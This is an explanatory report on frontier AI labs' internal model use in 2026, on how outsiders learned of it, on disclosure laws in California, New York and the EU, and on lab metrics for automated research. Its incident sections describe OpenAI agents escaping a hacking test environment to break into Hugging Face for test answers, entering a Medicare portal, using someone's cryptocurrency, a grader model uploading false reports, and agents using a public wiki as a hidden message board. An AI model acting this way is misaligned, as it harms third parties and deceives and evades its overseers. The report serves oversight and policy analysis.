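When a laboratory uses its own model internally, people outside the company don't normally encounter it. In 2026, outsiders learned of such use at Anthropic and OpenAI in very different ways. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computer systems during internal training and testing, and the public learned of many of these incidents only months later.

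### Six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an AI model with abilities useful for attacking computer systems, on 7 April 2026. The model had been available inside the company for at least six weeks by then, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, so internal use must have begun by 24 February.

The first news came from a leak in late March, when journalists found a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured online data store. The draft named the model, described it as more capable than any earlier Claude and warned of its cybersecurity risks. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few customers. Outsiders now knew that the model existed, but a draft product announcement describes what a model can do, not how many of the developer's staff rely on it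 or for what work.

The April announcement disclosed much more. Anthropic published test results and a long safety report, which included some claims about staff productivity. It also said it would offer the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools.

Apart from the leak, Anthropic controlled what outsiders learned and when. If Anthropic had decided in March not to offer the model to anyone, it could have kept using the model without announcing it.

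### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had much less control over the timing of its first big disclosure. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The company had been testing how well several models could hack, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

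The public learned in stages about the main model involved in the break-in. OpenAI's first statement mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company explained that the second model was an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release, so outsiders would probably not have heard of it without the break-in. In late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the company had begun training several such research models in May and June.

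OpenAI was slow to give details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI published the report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

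The August report also showed that the trouble had started much earlier. OpenAI dated the first unauthorised activity to 12 May, and one of its teams noticed some of it later that month. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant the outage was. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) described this as a failure to act on several warning signs. Even the people at OpenAI responsible for stopping the agents' unauthorised activity were therefore unaware of some of it.

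### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into Services Australia's website for Medicare statistics and retrieved data, some of it not public. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

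Australians learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days after the event, while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. The company took at least another 29 days to email Services Australia, on 10 September. Staff did not read the email for a day and a half because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 24 September, after 14 days (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

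OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company had wanted to finish its investigation so it could give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), but it accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Outsiders still could not check what the agent had done. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the site's own code seemed to direct visitors to the data, so the agent might not have needed to break in. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Within days, ministers released OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which described a weakness that the model had found and used. This makes the innocent explanation less likely, although the email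 is only OpenAI's own account.

### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI came under pressure to report misalignment, cases in which a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise or want, and began publishing such reports in September. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and OpenAI discussed this publicly only afterwards. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training and testing. OpenAI promised its own reporting framework, but Fortune (2026) reported in early September that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary one would be enough.

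According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published the first six reports under the new framework on 16 September. By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June; the earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October.

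In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI's report didn't name the government, and the company did not immediately answer when Fortune asked. In another case, a model being tested on 26 June paid for something with someone else's cryptocurrency. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in mid-October. In the case from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload false reports of what it had found.

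OpenAI has also disclosed problems that arose when its staff began to use a new model. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company halted a limited internal rollout after the model kept trying to get around its restrictions. OpenAI later resumed the rollout on a restricted basis.

### How long outsiders waited

| Event | When it happened (2026) | When outsiders learned of it | Who disclosed it | Delay |
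|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February or earlier | Late March (leak); 7 April (announcement) | Journalists; Anthropic | About a month or more; six weeks or more |
| First unauthorised activity leading up to the Hugging Face break-in | 12 May | 26 August | OpenAI | 106 days |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | 10 September (email to the agency); 24 September (public) | OpenAI; the prime minister | 83 days; 97 days |
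| Break-in at Hugging Face | From 10 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 6 days |
| OpenAI's part in that break-in | From 10 July | 21 July | OpenAI | 11 days |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | January to 6 October, mostly May and June | By 16 October | OpenAI | From 10 days or less to several months |

The delay was shortest when the victim noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face detected the agents, stopped them and told the public three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing, so it depended on OpenAI to find and report the breach. Two cases can't establish a rule, but Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team and AI tools, and many organisations an agent might get into are less well prepared.

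### Why internal use is hard to see

Companies usually test and document an AI model because they plan to release it. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this approach to product testing in other industries. A carmaker crash-tests a car before selling it because the main danger is to the people who will use it. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Testing just before release is too late to prevent any of these.

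METR recommended that developers test models for dangerous abilities before their staff use them widely. It pointed out that researchers who work with dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work. It also objected to developers building models in secret and announcing them only on release, because this exposes the public to a risk it doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to.

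The Hugging Face case supports METR's main point, since tests timed to a release would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. But it also shows the limits of early testing, because OpenAI's test of the prototype for the kind of dangerous ability METR had in mind led to the break-in. Better containment and monitoring, which METR also recommended, would have helped more than another test.

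Stix and colleagues, also writing in 2025, added a commercial reason to expect less visibility. AI researchers are among a laboratory's scarcest and most expensive employees. If a model can do their work, the company with the best model can improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs and extend its lead. Selling the model earns money but also lets competitors use it. A leading company might therefore release less and keep its best systems to itself, possibly for as long as it uses them.

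Stix and colleagues based this prediction on incentives and acknowledged that outsiders knew little about existing practice. OpenAI's prototype shows that a developer can have a highly capable model that it never intends to release. It doesn't show that OpenAI withheld the model to stay ahead, because laboratories build many experimental models that they never expect to sell. Mythos Preview doesn't fit the prediction well either, since Anthropic offered it to selected outside organisations after a few weeks and cited security as the reason for restricting access.

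### The case for secrecy

The risk of theft is a serious reason to keep quiet about a new model. A developer can withdraw a model from customers or stop its own staff from using it, but it can't undo the theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. METR argues for more openness but accepts that transparency can weaken security and that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret offers some protection. This argument is particularly strong for Mythos Preview, because criminals and foreign intelligence services would have learned from an announcement in February that Anthropic had a tool worth stealing, before the company had finished testing it or decided who should have it.

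Disclosure can also help rivals, even if it contains no technical detail. Suppose a laboratory is considering ten expensive research projects and doesn't know which will work. If a competitor announces that one of those ideas has produced a much better model, the laboratory can drop the other nine. The competitor loses part of its lead, and the public may also lose if the laboratory is less careful about safety. A company that expects to give away its discoveries like this has less reason to pay for them.

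Disclosing an incident early also has risks. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare breach in August, other people could have exploited the same weakness before Services Australia fixed it. First accounts are also often incomplete. OpenAI called its prototype a "pre-release" model, then had to explain a week later that no release was planned. Officials can act more easily on a full report than on a series of corrections.

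These are good reasons to withhold technical details, and sometimes the existence of a model, from the public for a while. They apply less to confidential reports to regulators, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely. They don't justify withholding a breach from its victim. Services Australia could not fix the weakness until it knew about it, so OpenAI's wait of at least 29 days protected nobody and left the website exposed for longer.

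Neither METR nor Stix and colleagues ask for complete openness. METR models its approach on security researchers, who report software flaws without immediately making them public. It wants developers to publish their rules for deciding when to build more powerful models and how to handle the risks, and it wants stronger protection for whistleblowers who report violations of those rules. Stix and colleagues would have developers write a safety document before using a system internally and share it with selected staff and government agencies. They suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return.

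Maheshwari and colleagues similarly propose that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Most information about threats from the company's own employees would go to regulators in confidence. Under either proposal, the public still could not tell whether a company was keeping something secret for safety or to avoid embarrassment, but a regulator might be able to.

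### Why incidents give a biased picture

The published incidents are a poor sample of what happens inside a laboratory, and incidents are especially unlikely to reveal AI research automation. Outsiders are most likely to notice an agent that reaches their own systems. An agent that designs experiments or writes training code for the next model may never contact anything outside the company, so outsiders might not notice even a serious mistake.

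The published cases also depend on where the developer looked. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through old records after the Hugging Face break-in. Cases may be concentrated in May and June because its agents behaved worst then, or because its reviewers searched those months most closely. OpenAI then decided what to publish. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of those may have been trivial, and a single incident can include many episodes, but the 19 published cases are clearly a small selection.

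The delays are also hard to compare, because a list published by 16 October could include October cases only if they became public quickly. The case from 6 October became public within ten days, while many cases from June took three months or more. OpenAI may have become faster, since it now monitors all of its training and evaluation runs of this kind. But if other incidents from early October took three months to become public, they would not appear until January 2027.

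Outsiders also can't compare companies by counting their published cases. Suppose two laboratories each have a thousand incidents a year. If one searches its records and publishes 19 of them, while the other never searches, the first appears to have the more dangerous agents.

Incidents can make internal use look either more or less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so even 10,000 genuine incidents would be fewer than one in 100,000. But that rate would include only the cases OpenAI detected, and its reviewers relied partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune reported in September that, in OpenAI's own tests, this reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in its later model Astra. The same kind of review could therefore find fewer incidents in newer models even if they misbehave just as often.

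## What the law makes frontier developers reveal about internal use

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on how frontier developers use their models internally, but none requires a developer to tell the public how much of its research is done by AI. Developers publish a general plan for managing risks, and most of what they must report about a particular model's internal use goes to a regulator in confidence. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

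| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on internal use | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | The same | Description of how the developer has used the model, due by release |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
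| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the most serious risks | No provision | General EU whistleblower rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

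These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. It must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The law doesn't define "extensively", so developers decide when a review is due. Because a framework describes general procedures, readers may learn that the company reviews every powerful model before wide internal use, but not whether it has recently reviewed a particular model or what that model now does.

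Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, to the extent those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

The confidential summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services. The law sets no minimum content for them, and developers can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable. The office may pass whistleblower and incident reports to lawmakers and other agencies, but the provision allowing this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. From 2027 the office must also report to the legislature every year on incidents, but it doesn't have to report on internal use.

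The definition of catastrophic risk narrows these duties further. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Automated research is not on that list, so a laboratory whose agents did nearly all of its research would have to report this only to the extent that it affected one of the listed dangers.

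Developers must publish a report on a specific model when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to someone outside the company for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reads this as requiring a public summary of internal-use assessments too. The text partly supports this, because the published report must summarise risk assessments made under the framework, and the framework must cover internal use. But it is more convincing to read the law as keeping internal-use assessments confidential, because it creates a separate, confidential channel for them, which would make little sense if developers had to publish the same material. Legislators also removed those assessments from the public requirements before passing the bill.

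Only four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- someone gains access to a model's weights or alters them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

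The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, concludes that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The first three categories of reportable incident clearly don't fit, since the break-in caused no known injury or catastrophe. The fourth is more arguable, because the agents escaped from a test of hacking, not of deception. Even if the break-in had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it only to the state office.

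SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who builds research agents but has no such responsibility would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations and is little help to someone worried about a legal practice.

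### New York's RAISE Act

New York's original bill went further than California's law, SB 53. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and almost the same list of topics that a developer's framework must cover.

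New York's regulator has more control over the summaries. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, and the regulator may share the summaries with other parts of government. The regulator's annual report, due from 2028, can include any information the regulator considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe internal use in general terms.

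Two points in the text could cause disputes. The law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer could argue that a model its staff use only in San Francisco is outside the law until release. In what looks like a drafting error, the law also exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably still treat the summaries as exempt, because section 1422 itself calls for confidential submission, but a journalist could challenge the exemption.

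### The European Union's rules

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with the EU's approach, which relies more on reports to regulators than on publication. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice sets out the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

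A developer that signs the code must give the AI Office a report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the European market. According to the passage quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe how the developer has used the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This requirement comes closer than either American law to covering AI research automation. A developer whose model wrote training code for its successor would have to mention it, but would not have to say how much of the training code the model wrote or how much time it saved. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

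It is unclear whether the Act covers internal use before release. As adopted in 2024, it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. One of its recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, also says the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, where the leading American developers do most of their research.

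The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator could argue that a test is no longer protected once an agent enters another company's computers. The developer could reply that it never meant to test anything there. The Act's definition of putting a system into service also includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. If a developer's engineers in Paris use an unreleased model every day to maintain its products, it would be hard to call that use research.

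### A model used internally for six weeks

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco starts using a new model internally on 1 February 2027 and releases it worldwide on 15 March. Some of its staff in New York use the model too. The company has signed the EU's code, files its American summaries at the end of each quarter, and has no serious incidents.

| Rules | What the public learns | What the regulator learns in confidence | What nobody outside has to learn |
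|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 March: intended uses and summaries of risk assessments | 31 March: summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | Which tasks the model did, how much, and whether research sped up |
| New York | The same | The same | The same |
| European Union | Possibly a summary, after release | Perhaps before February: that the model exists. By 15 March: how the developer has used it | How much the model did and whether research sped up |

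The American regulators receive their summaries 58 days after internal use began and 16 days after the public could first try the model. If internal use had begun on a different date, they could have received a summary before the public release. With a filing every 91 days, the six weeks between first internal use and public release have a 46% chance of including one (42 / 91). A summary filed in those weeks would cover the new model only if the developer had already assessed its internal use.

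The European Commission might learn of a new model first. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the computing threshold, or of knowing that it will, which can be before training ends. The notice covers the model's existence and size, but not how staff use it.

The dates also depend on what counts as a release. If the developer lets a few customers try the model in the fourth week, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before announcing it, the American laws require a public report then, unless the trial's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could describe many early trials as evaluation.

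If the developer never releases the model, the public learns nothing about it under any of these rules. The American regulators would still receive their summaries, but the EU's AI Office would not receive a model report, because that duty depends on putting the model on the market. OpenAI's research prototype would have been in this position without the break-in.

### What the rules don't measure

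In January 2026 Toner and colleagues found that the new transparency laws did not focus on indicators of AI research automation. Their workshop had identified several useful ones, including the size and difficulty of the tasks that researchers delegate to AI, the gap between a company's internal and public models, and how quickly its training methods improve. One way to measure the last is to track how much computing a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance in training. If that amount fell faster each quarter, AI might be speeding up the research. None of the three sets of rules requires companies to report this figure.

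The final text of New York's later law doesn't include such indicators either, but it lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The regulator could use this power to ask developers what share of research tasks AI completes, without waiting for a new law.

Several bills would add to what developers must report. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced one of them, the federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would require developers to send the Department of Commerce internal-use summaries like those California requires. It would also make any loss of control of a model a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The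 largest developers would have to give licensed outside organisations access to their records, staff and systems, and those organisations would assess the risks of internal use at least every six months. They could check a developer's claims about automation, but the bill doesn't require them to measure automation.

Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, does mention automated research. According to the Institute for Progress, it would require a report when an internal model shows "the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research "when unprompted". That condition could exclude most of the relevant cases, because a model that speeds up research on its developer's instructions is not acting unprompted. Both bills were still before Congress when the institute wrote. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* proposed copying California's list of topics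 for the framework, including the undefined phrase about extensive internal use.

### Proposals to fill the gap

Charnock and colleagues propose specific questions about internal models in four categories, and discuss what answering them could cost.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; share of internal computing that runs internal models | Difficult tests are hard to run reliably, and the best models may be close to the maximum score |
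| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Rivals could learn of new uses, and thin oversight could attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models and has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Poor results could damage its reputation |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how often the rules change | Companies could point to weaker rivals to justify doing no more |

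Because answering everything would be a burden, the researchers pick four questions to start with. They ask what worrying behaviour a company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders could track that proportion over time, but it measures oversight rather than automation. A laboratory could have AI write every change and still report 100% if experts reviewed them all.

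Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. These reports would be separate from product launches, because a report tied to a release can miss work that didn't contribute to the released model. In the six-week example, the start of internal use on 1 February would probably trigger a report, so regulators wouldn't have to wait until the end of March.

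Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describe a single report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. The developer would have to argue that its new model is safe to use internally, describe the safeguards and state the remaining risks. To limit the work, it could generally report on only its most capable or riskiest internal model. Maheshwari and colleagues interpret the rules as already requiring reports on safeguards and remaining risks. But the American laws require only a summary of any assessment, so a developer could probably comply with much less.

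The Institute for Progress wants companies to voluntarily publish how much computing goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review or correct the AI's work, and how employment of research staff is changing. It wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers.

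The institute doesn't explain in detail why publishing figures on automation should stay voluntary, but it wants any new policy to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people could misuse. Under a voluntary system, companies would choose which figures to release, so a company could publish its productivity gains and leave out how rarely anyone checks the work. Toner and colleagues had already found voluntary information on automation patchy and open to selective reporting.

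### Objections from industry and elsewhere

The California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists the trade group TechNet among those that opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, with the caveat that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. The legislature justified keeping reports on incidents and internal use secret by finding that making them public could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

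Hochul's complaint about vague duties also applies to internal use. Developers don't know exactly when internal use becomes "extensive" or how much a summary should contain. A precise rule would be easier to follow and enforce, but it could soon be out of date. For example, a rule based on the number of employees with access to a model would not cover a laboratory where five people direct thousands of agents.

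Charnock and colleagues concede that significant changes may be frequent, so reporting after each one could lead developers to rush their reports or fill them in badly. They also acknowledge that companies might treat a proposed standard as the most they need to do. Charnock and colleagues would keep commercially sensitive detail confidential. The Institute for Progress would keep some breakthroughs secret, but says that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial sensitivity.

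### Enforcement so far

Only a state's attorney general can sue over breaches of the disclosure duties in the American laws, though New York's financial regulator can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, so outsiders can in principle hold it to that framework, but they would need evidence of what happened inside the company, and the reports most likely to contain it are confidential. The American fines are also small for large developers. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's could reach $600 million.

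The most visible enforcement effort is European. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web also reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

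According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines, so it could obtain information that neither company has published. To penalise either company for what its agents did during internal tests, it would first have to show that the research exemption doesn't apply. If it failed, the EU's rules would still cover released models, but developers would have a strong argument that much of their internal testing is exempt.

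## What laboratories publish about AI doing their research

In autumn 2026 three frontier developers published figures on how much of their own research AI does, although no law required it. OpenAI estimated that, of the tasks researchers gave its agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human. The figures aren't directly comparable because each company measured something different, and none of them measures how much faster research now goes.

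### What a laboratory could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to answer three questions: how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still oversee the work. Most existing data come from benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do. These concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. A high score also doesn't show how much time a model saves in a real laboratory.

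Nine of the metrics appear below, with the effort that Chan and colleagues expect each to take.

| Metric | What a company would record | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | How well models do on set research tasks | Low |
| Staff surveys | How much more productive researchers think AI makes them | Low |
| Headcount | How many researchers the company employs | Low |
| Computing | How the company divides its computing between uses | Low |
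| Capital share | How much research spending goes on capital, such as computing, and not on people | Low |
| Researchers' time | How staff divide their hours between tasks | Moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems undermine the research or its controls | Moderate |
| Randomised trials | How human and AI work compare under controlled conditions | High |
| Oversight reviews | How well past checks caught errors made by AI | High |

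No single metric is enough. For example, a laboratory letting AI make more high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising. Laboratories have mostly published figures that take little effort to collect, and none of the figures discussed below comes from a randomised trial.

A company also needs a list of the tasks that make up AI research. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, has published one modelled on O*NET, the US database of occupational tasks. It has six phases, which a search for a cheaper way to train models might go through like this:

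1. Decide: a team chooses this project over others.
2. Design: it works out the method and writes a specification.
3. Build: it writes the code and assembles the data.
4. Run: it trains a test model and keeps the machines working.
5. Analyse: it works out whether the method helped.
6. Communicate: it reports the result to colleagues.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) uses this list to sort the text its researchers' agents produce. In January most of that text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. One sentence advising a team to abandon an experiment may matter more than the thousands of lines of code an agent wrote for it.

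### What OpenAI's agents cost and how long they run

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second OpenAI report published on 18 November, gave a figure of $2,400 for October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI calculated both amounts from its API list prices, so they show what a customer would have paid, not what the agents cost OpenAI. If researchers moved to a model that cost twice as much per token, the amount would double even if the agents did no extra work.

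Use is very uneven. In August the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, nearly twelve times the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so differences between their jobs may explain part of this range.

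OpenAI also added up the hours its agents ran. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. In mid-August, agents ran for 24.8 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, for every workday of human labour. By October, they were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day.

These hours don't mean that research became 3.1 or 5.7 times more productive. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes this point about the August figure. A researcher can have three agents try different repairs for the same fault and keep only one, so two thirds of the running time goes to work the researcher doesn't use. In October, on average, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so a lot of the work may go unused.

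Other OpenAI figures come closer to measuring research output. In August, researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown greatly, which could explain some of the increase. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen. These declines are better evidence that agents have replaced some human work, though only in troubleshooting.

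### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI measured how often agents succeed by having an AI classifier assess the tasks researchers had given them. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. In its September report, it counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

Suppose 100 tasks include 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain results. The published success rate, which excludes the uncertain results, would be 50%. The true rate would be 40% if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 60% if they had all succeeded. Failure may be harder to establish than success, or the reverse, so outsiders can't tell whether the exclusion raises or lowers the published rate.

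The November report estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI cautions that the mix of tasks also changed, so the increase could come from better agents, better choices about which tasks to give them, or both.

The effect of the mix can be large, because agents are much better at some jobs than others. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, and that the agents' ability at each never changed:

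- With 10% monitoring and 90% inference code, the overall rate would be (0.1 × 79) + (0.9 × 25) = 30.4%.
- With 40% monitoring and 60% inference code, it would be (0.4 × 79) + (0.6 × 25) = 46.6%.

The rate would rise by 16 points even if the agents did not improve. Researchers who learn what agents do well will probably delegate more of that work, which would raise the rate this way. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level work than before, which could lower the rate and hide real progress. Grouping tasks by length solves only part of the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same group.

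In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI said in the same report that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is consistent with the 35% success rate for much shorter tasks in October, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed.

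The November report also includes a survey of researchers' views on the agents. The median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team of six with the agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each remaining person is about 1.67 times as productive (10 / 6). This estimate is rough because the trade was hypothetical.

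In interviews, staff complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore have begun to contribute to the ideas behind new models, which running time and success rates don't measure.

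### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how much of the research Claude does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The figure for research comes from an index that uses Epoch AI's six levels of automation, which resemble the levels used for self-driving cars.

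| Level | Claude's role | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From none to assisting a person | Under 10% |
| AL3 | Collaborates with a person | About two thirds |
| AL4 | Does most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision | 26% |
| AL5 | Works with no human involvement | 0% |

The shares for AL0 to AL3 follow from Anthropic's statement that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February.

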